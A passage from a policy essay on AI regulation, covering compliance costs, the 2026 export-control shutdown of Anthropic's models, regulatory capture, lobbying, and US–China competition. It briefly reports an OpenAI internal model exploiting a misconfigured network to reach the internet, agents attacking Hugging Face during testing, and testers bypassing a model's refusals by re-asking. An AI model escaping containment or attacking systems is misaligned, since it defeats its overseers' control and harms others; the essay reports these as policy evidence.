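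California's law could cause almost no delay in releasing new models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that a developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risk assessments before releasing it. The developer can write most of the report while finishing the model. It must also review its safety framework every year and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

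The estimates leave out the cost of acting on bad test results. The New York bill that Rinehart examined barred developers from releasing "unreasonably" risky models, and holding back one important model for a month could cost far more than years of paperwork. New York has since moved its law closer to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

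### The releases held up in June 2026

The US government accidentally tested the effects of such a delay. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Fable 5 came back on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 26 June, OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners.

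RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt companies' profits, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

That damage is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. But the company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus calls the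 June restrictions a risk to its reputation, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports no figure for lost sales.

A rough upper limit on Anthropic's lost revenue is $2.4 billion, its total revenue for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, based on the second-quarter average of about $127 million a day. Two models that had been on sale for three days would probably have earned only a fraction of that, and some of their customers will have switched to other Claude models.

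Investors had more reason to worry about what the government might do next. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch left its central forecast of Anthropic's future revenue unchanged after the ban. But it lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion when the government lifted the controls. Anthropic sold its shares in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

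The shutdown also had some benefit. FutureSearch notes that before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use a reported jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. If the delay cost Anthropic and its customers a total of $1 billion, the filter and any other safety gains would have had to lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 to offset that cost. But Anthropic might have made the same repair without switching the models off.

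We can't tell from one short interruption how much a permanent approval system would slow useful AI. Anthropic's best-selling coding product kept running on older models, and customers had barely started to depend on the new ones. Khan complained mainly that the administration had dismissed the risks and so hadn't hired the experts it needed to judge a model. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a formal process to replace one-off decisions, according to PYMNTS. A company that knows about a two-week test a year ahead can plan around it, which isn't possible with an order that arrives three days after a launch.

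### Accidents slow a technology too

Even without regulation, accidents can delay AI. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access, and the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, Lorica reports. A much worse accident could turn the public against AI and lead to far harsher rules than legislators would have passed beforehand. If modest regulation now prevented such an accident, it might speed up useful AI in the long run.

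Nuclear power is the usual example of regulation holding back a useful technology. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany quickly shut down eight of its 17 reactors. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost at billions of euros a year, mainly because the extra air pollution killed more people.

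The American experience fits the argument less well. Utilities were cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Safety rules were one cause of the rising costs, and regulators added more rules after the accident. Reactors had needed licences long before 1979, so strict regulation did not prevent the accident or the public's distrust.

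Aviation is a more encouraging case. American aircraft makers supported federal safety rules in the 1920s, partly because crashes were frightening customers away. Airlines have since become heavily regulated and very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Passenger numbers grew greatly over the same period.

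The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when oversight is too weak. American regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion, enough to fund a great deal of extra testing.

Regulation may not have caused aviation's growth, since jet engines also improved and fares fell. By contrast, American manufacturers' deliveries of small private planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. The manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits, but recessions and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales.

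Aviation also became safe partly by investigating crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. AI developers can learn the same way from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. They can't rely on this method to prevent catastrophes, because even the first one could do far too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

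## Would regulation entrench the largest AI companies?

Regulation could entrench the largest AI companies because compliance takes a bigger share of a small company's money and because big companies have the influence to shape the rules. A rule that costs a frontier developer only what it spends on computing in half an hour could still hurt a much smaller rival. Some critics go further and say that large AI companies ask for regulation precisely because it will keep competitors out.

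### The same bill for a giant and a start-up

Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year in testing, audits and staff. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $100 million, and it could equal the smaller company's entire profit. The cost isn't much lower for a small company, because testing a model well for knowledge of biological weapons takes about as much work whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

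| Yearly revenue | A law costing $10 million a year | A law costing $1.1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 1.1% |
| $500 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.002% |

The right-hand column uses the high end of Rinehart's estimates for the first-year cost of New York's original bill. Even the smallest company in the table could probably afford that cost.

Measuring compliance costs against revenue also exaggerates the barrier to joining the frontier. A newcomer has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars of its investors' money on training before it sells anything. If training costs $500 million, another $10 million for compliance makes entry 2% more expensive. The price of computing power keeps out far more competitors than compliance does. The burden is more serious for companies behind the frontier, such as one that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals,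 if the law covers them at all.

Waiting for a licence can hurt a start-up more than paying for one. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month runs out of money in a year. A three-month wait uses up a quarter of that money, while a large company can keep selling its older models as it waits.

The GDPR provides some of the best evidence that regulation can concentrate a digital market. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018. A week after enforcement began in May, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15%, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most because websites tended to keep their services and drop smaller ones.

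Compliance costs alone don't explain this, because the websites chose which vendors to drop. A website that shares personal data with a careless vendor may get into legal trouble, so a well-known vendor looks safer. A hospital buying an AI tool could reason the same way. Rules on its use of AI might push it towards the largest suppliers even if those rules placed no duties on developers, so use-based regulation can entrench big companies too.

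By the end of 2018 the effect was gone in most of the market, but concentration in advertising, which had risen by 25% at first, was still 6% above its old level. Johnson and colleagues put more trust in the short-run results, since vendor use had been growing anyway and they had no good comparison group. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The effect may have faded because competition recovered, or only because websites noticed that nobody was enforcing the law.

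### Stigler's theory and its limits

"The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of why an industry might want regulation. A government can do things for companies that they can't legally do for themselves, such as shutting out new competitors or fixing prices. Each company gains a lot from this, so it lobbies hard, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. Politicians need money and votes, which the industry can help provide. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

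Stigler concluded that an industry normally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

This goes too far as a general law. An assessment in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. In 1978 Congress voted to abolish the airline controls even though most of the big airlines wanted to keep them, which is hard to explain if the industry controlled its regulator.

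Sam Peltzman, who blamed the 1962 drug amendments for the fall in new medicines, later defended a milder version of the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that rules that improve health or safety overall can still favour established companies, which bear the costs more easily. Peltzman's examples are drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many small banks to close. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, though, so the reforms were not the only cause. On this view, a law that would help Google is a bad one only if the harm from lost competition outweighs the harm the law prevents.

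*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and those companies know much more than officials do. Officials who realise this ask the companies for advice. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, said of finding the right approach that "you really can't do it without members of the industry" (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, 2026). Ball adds that lawyers, universities, healthcare companies and the media could also try to influence a central regulator by asking it to protect them from AI.

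### From Altman's licence to Amodei's speed limit

The accusation that regulation would entrench the largest AI companies dates from the start of the political debate. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke the rules. He said that smaller companies and open-source projects should be left alone, but many people thought he was seeking protection for a market leader.

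Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared advocates of AI regulation to "Baptists and bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle had coined the phrase because both groups supported bans on selling alcohol, Baptists on principle and bootleggers because the bans removed legal competition. Andreessen said AI executives who wanted regulation were the bootleggers, and that they hoped for a cartel protected by the government.

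Altman later changed position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

When Amodei called for slower AI progress in September 2026, people who disagree with each other about almost everything else accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Amodei wrote that the company's support for regulation had drawn such accusations before.

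David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of wanting an approval process that would override product liability. The complaint about liability doesn't fit Amodei's November proposals, which would keep companies liable for carelessness even if they had followed every regulation.

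In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. His concern is fair, because the threshold is a tenth of California's. A training run that reaches it probably costs several million dollars, which many start-ups can afford, and more of them will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

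Dave Karpf wants more government involvement. He believes Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the law to require of everyone. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

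It is more useful to ask whether a competent newcomer could follow the rules at a reasonable cost than to argue about companies' motives. Motives won't settle the question, because a company that wants to burden its rivals will ask legislators to make its own practices compulsory, and so will a company that is tired of being the only careful one.

### What the companies have lobbied for

The largest AI companies would presumably support strict rules if they believed such rules would protect them, but most have opposed them. The latest example is the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on an AI bill. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) found in September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

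| Proposal | Supported or accepted stricter rules | Wanted lighter rules or none |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Anthropic (cautiously, after amendments), Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Ten-year ban on state AI regulation, 2025 | Anthropic opposed the ban | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead |
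| EU code of practice, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed | Meta refused to sign |
| Senate Commerce talks, 2026 | Anthropic doubted they would go far enough | OpenAI supported them |

Ball, who dislikes the idea of a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic is the main exception in the table, so the suspicion that it wants to burden its rivals is more plausible than the same suspicion about the whole industry.

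Capture can also weaken rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, whether too strict or too lax. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, but most did not think companies had already captured American policy.

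| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering which problems officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and taking part in official consultations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing the researchers whom officials consult |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials find out |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for successful people |
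| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the press coverage that officials see |

These are opinions from a small group, and the interviewer showed them a list of possible channels, which may have shaped their answers. But they gave specific examples. They said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the training compute threshold for its stricter rules. One expert worried that companies would get legislators to move duties from developers to the businesses that use their models. Support for regulating uses rather than models can be sincere, but a developer could also argue for it to shift duties onto others.

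Companies can also weaken rules by delaying them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how tobacco and fossil fuel companies followed a "Deny and Delay Playbook", funding biased science and insisting that nobody yet knew enough to act. It adds that most computer science professors have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Governments need some advisers without such ties, although the ties don't make the professors' research wrong.

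### The money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' executives and investors also spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They spent it mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

There were two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic gave its millions to a related nonprofit on condition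 that none of it be spent on elections, but that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election.

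So far the money seems to have achieved little, and Altman said in October that it clearly wasn't working. But the best-known AI investors and the president of one of the largest AI companies paid for lighter rules, which they would hardly have done if they expected strict ones to protect them. In the most expensive race, though, supporters of regulation outspent their opponents by nearly two to one.

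### When rivals agree to slow down

Amodei's pacing proposals call for competitors to coordinate, which American antitrust law exists partly to stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Any company may decide on its own to slow down, but rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking the law.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes AI subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

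In their complaint, which contains no leaked emails, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief said the next day that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver proves the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

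The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but sincerity may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly to prevent unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. But the plaintiffs must prove that an agreement exists, and liking someone's essay is very different from promising to delay a product. Sharing methods for testing or containing agents should also be much safer legally than agreeing on release dates.

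There are good reasons to distrust such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". If Congress grants one anyway, it could limit the exemption to named safety subjects, require published minutes and set an expiry date.

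A legal speed limit would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of keeping a promise to its rivals. Companies can campaign together for such a law. The Supreme Court allowed joint lobbying in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against their competitors in trucking.

But a speed limit can still protect incumbents, depending on its design. If it applies only above a certain level of capability, the companies behind can catch up with the leader. If every company has to wait 60 days between models, the gaps between companies stay roughly the same, and all the established ones can sell their existing models for longer.

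### Can better design prevent it?

The simplest way to protect small companies from the cost of regulation is to exempt them. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If complying with a law cost $10 million, a developer of that size would spend less than 2% of its yearly revenue on it, compared with 10% for a company with $100 million in revenue.

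But a revenue test can miss dangerous companies. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling anything. A threshold based on research spending would be more likely to catch a company like that. Any threshold may also discourage companies from growing past it, as the French 50-employee rules did.

Where a developer needs approval, published criteria would make favouritism harder. If the regulator announced its tests in advance, decided by a deadline and gave written reasons, a newcomer would know what to prepare and could go to court if the regulator had approved an established company on weaker evidence. But companies can train their models to pass a test they have seen, so the regulator would have to keep some questions secret. It would also need staff who can write good tests without the industry's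 help. Wei and colleagues recommend building that expertise inside government and among independent groups.

Auditors are more likely to be honest if the companies they check don't choose or pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

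A second team can measure a chimney again more easily than it can repeat a judgement about a model, so the results might be weaker for AI. But money needn't be an obstacle. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Paying 100 evaluators that much would cost $40 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. A levy on the largest developers could fund these salaries, which would remove much of the temptation for evaluators to leave for the companies they evaluate.

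### Which rules would entrench the most?

Licensing is the policy most likely to entrench the largest AI companies. It adds delay, which start-ups are least able to withstand, and it lets officials refuse newcomers. Private agreements to slow down are almost as likely to favour large companies, because the companies set the terms themselves. Compulsory insurance could also favour incumbents, since an insurer may charge more to cover a company with no record and little money. The effect of compulsory audits depends largely on who pays for them and whether small companies are exempt.

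Rules on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are the least likely to entrench the largest companies, provided that the heavier duties apply only to large developers. They cost little to comply with, and nobody can use them to keep a competitor's model off the market. They also give officials information they would otherwise have to get from lobbyists. Companies are more likely to capture these rules by persuading legislators to accept reports too vague to be useful.

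## Would one country's rules only move the danger abroad?

Critics of regulation argue that because a country's laws don't bind everyone who builds AI, regulated developers might move abroad, a rival country might take the lead in AI, or people might switch to foreign open-weight models that no domestic rule controls. There is little evidence that developers will leave, but foreign open-weight models already limit what domestic rules can do.

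### Will developers leave?

A company that sells over the internet can base itself almost anywhere. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China within months of its founding in 2017, when the government cracked down on crypto trading. But moving didn't protect it from the laws of countries where it had customers. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

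AI laws can work the same way. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its offices are, so a developer can avoid the law only by giving up its European customers. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the EU's code of practice.

Environmental rules in other industries have had only small effects on where companies invest, compared with other influences, according to a 2017 research review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato. Moving would also be difficult for frontier developers because they need specialist staff, investors, electricity and chips, which are hard to find together. American export rules give developers based in the United States another reason to stay. Since November 2026, companies have needed a licence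 to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad could lose that exemption.

Relocation is a bigger problem for rules on development than for rules on sales. A law that applies when a company sells a model doesn't cover a company that trains and tests a model abroad without selling it. A model can do harm before it is sold, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during testing. A strict limit on the speed of development would also give companies a much stronger reason to move than a duty to publish test results does.

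### One market's rules can become everyone's

Regulation can also spread. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. For example, Apple switched new iPhones everywhere to the USB-C charging port in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline.

Frontier models fit this pattern because they are expensive to train. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, so if European law requires it to test for dangerous capabilities or protect the parameters from theft, customers elsewhere benefit too. Even a rule aimed at some users can affect everyone. The June export controls on Anthropic's models applied only to foreign users, but the company switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains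 in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Companies can keep a product out of one market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from Europe. A country's rules also have little effect on a developer with no customers or property there. The AI Act covers powerful open-weight models, but the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no European assets.

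### When does slowing down alone reduce the risk?

A more serious argument is that if American developers slow down, Chinese ones might overtake them and build the most powerful systems with weaker safeguards. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the United States leads China in AI, and each country can race or slow down. The country whose models are the main danger adds 6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if it races and 2 if it slows. The other country adds 2 points if it races and 1 if it slows. If China overtakes the United States, the total chance of catastrophe is 10%, because the leading developers are then also the less careful ones.

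| Chance of catastrophe | Mostly American danger, China races | Mostly American danger, China slows | Mostly Chinese danger, China races | Mostly Chinese danger, China slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US races | 8% | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| US slows and keeps its lead | 4% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| US slows and China overtakes | 10% | – | 10% | – |

If the United States slows down while China races, the effect on total risk depends on how likely China is to overtake. The risk falls if that chance is below two thirds when American models are the main danger, or below one third when Chinese models are. A long lead therefore makes restraint safer, and restraint achieves more when the leader's own models are the most dangerous.

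The American side of the table seems closer to the truth about loss of control in 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company and the most capable models are American. The Chinese side may fit misuse better, because criminals can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

The table also leaves out the advantages of leading in AI. A government that expects military or economic power from it may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to stay ahead, even when slowing down would make everyone safer.

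### How long is the American lead?

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so researchers can measure them directly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January at four months.

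The gap is wider for hacking. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in October for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a joint British and American government test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

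These measurements are approximate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests to track the gap over several years, because each test suits the models of its time. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

A country with a lead of a few months could stay ahead after a short delay, but not if its developers were permanently slower than their rivals. If a law made American developers progress 20% more slowly while Chinese ones continued at full speed, a four-month lead would disappear in 20 months.

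Chinese developers might not continue at full speed, though, because they learn from American models. One method is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to block distillation are helping to delay Chinese releases such as GLM-5.5. If American progress helps Chinese developers, slowing it would slow them too, and they would find it harder to overtake American developers than to catch up with them.

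### Chips and rented computers

Computing power is the other main constraint on Chinese developers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it.

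Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, and linked data centres count as one. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's law applies, so a Chinese developer can't train a frontier model below the threshold.

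Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally cancels most of a Biden-era plan to control chip exports worldwide, including its controls on model parameters.

Losing overseas computing could delay Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that launches a model two months behind the frontier would be eight months behind just before its next release if its releases are six months apart, and 14 months behind if they are 12 months apart. Other Chinese developers might release something better in the meantime.

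Export controls therefore make it safer for American developers to slow down, which is why Amodei wants both. But the controls may work less well over time. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators broadly agreed that more restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Companies that build their own chips are harder to restrict, and their government has less reason to bargain for American chips.

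### What can domestic rules do about foreign open-weight models?

If American law required every closed model to refuse to help with hacking, a criminal could still download a Chinese model and run it privately, where no developer could monitor or block its use.

This is already a practical problem. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again. An attempt to take over a simulated company network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with a closed model from Anthropic, although V4-Pro got less far.

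The US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. Five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with similar hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against relying on restrictions for long, but restrictions can still help. Five months is enough time to repair a lot of software if defenders have access to the closed models first. The same delay would help much less against a biological weapon, because making and distributing a vaccine could take longer.

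Domestic rules also help against dangers that wouldn't move abroad. If an American company's AI agents break out of a test, the escape is just as harmful whether or not foreign models like Kimi exist, and a law requiring better containment would still help.

Governments have few good ways to control foreign models. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risk only if they target the right chokepoints. Limiting chips can delay the next model but does nothing about those already published. Banning the models at home would hurt law-abiding users most, including defenders. The Next Web notes in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after the attack. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it.

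### China has rules of its own

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. Under an official standard from 2024, developers are supposed to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. This process is closer to licensing than anything in California's law, but most of the test concerns political content, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't have covered an experiment like OpenAI's.

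Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risks from AI. In September 2025, a government-backed standards committee published a safety framework that covers loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons, though the framework is voluntary. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), President Xi Jinping said on a state visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity.

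Xi's statement doesn't commit China to a capability limit, a deadline or inspections. It may well be sincere, since a ruling party that values control has reason to fear losing control of AI. The statement also helps China present itself as a responsible partner to the 28 countries that, according to Asia Times, formed AI partnerships with it in July. What China permits is better evidence than what Xi said. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters six weeks after he spoke, so any official concern about loss of control has not yet stopped the release of a model that is very good at hacking.

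### The hotline and what an agreement could check

At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, which promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but neither government's statement requires such warnings.

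The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might think the US military was responsible. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, which could help both sides stop the agents. But this works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take the American defence secretary's call.

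Limits on AI development would need verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch each other's countries destroy their missiles, and the two countries eliminated nearly 2,700 in total.

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity, but a satellite can't show what the chips inside are calculating. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check their records against the developer's account of its training runs. This could reveal a large undeclared run, unless the country had hidden the chips.

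Rival governments have never tried to verify limits on AI development by monitoring chips. Such monitoring would miss progress that needs little training compute, such as better algorithms or tools, so a limit on the size of training runs would be much easier to verify than a limit on the speed of research. Export controls make monitoring harder because they encourage China to make its own chips, and China is unlikely to build American-designed monitoring into them.

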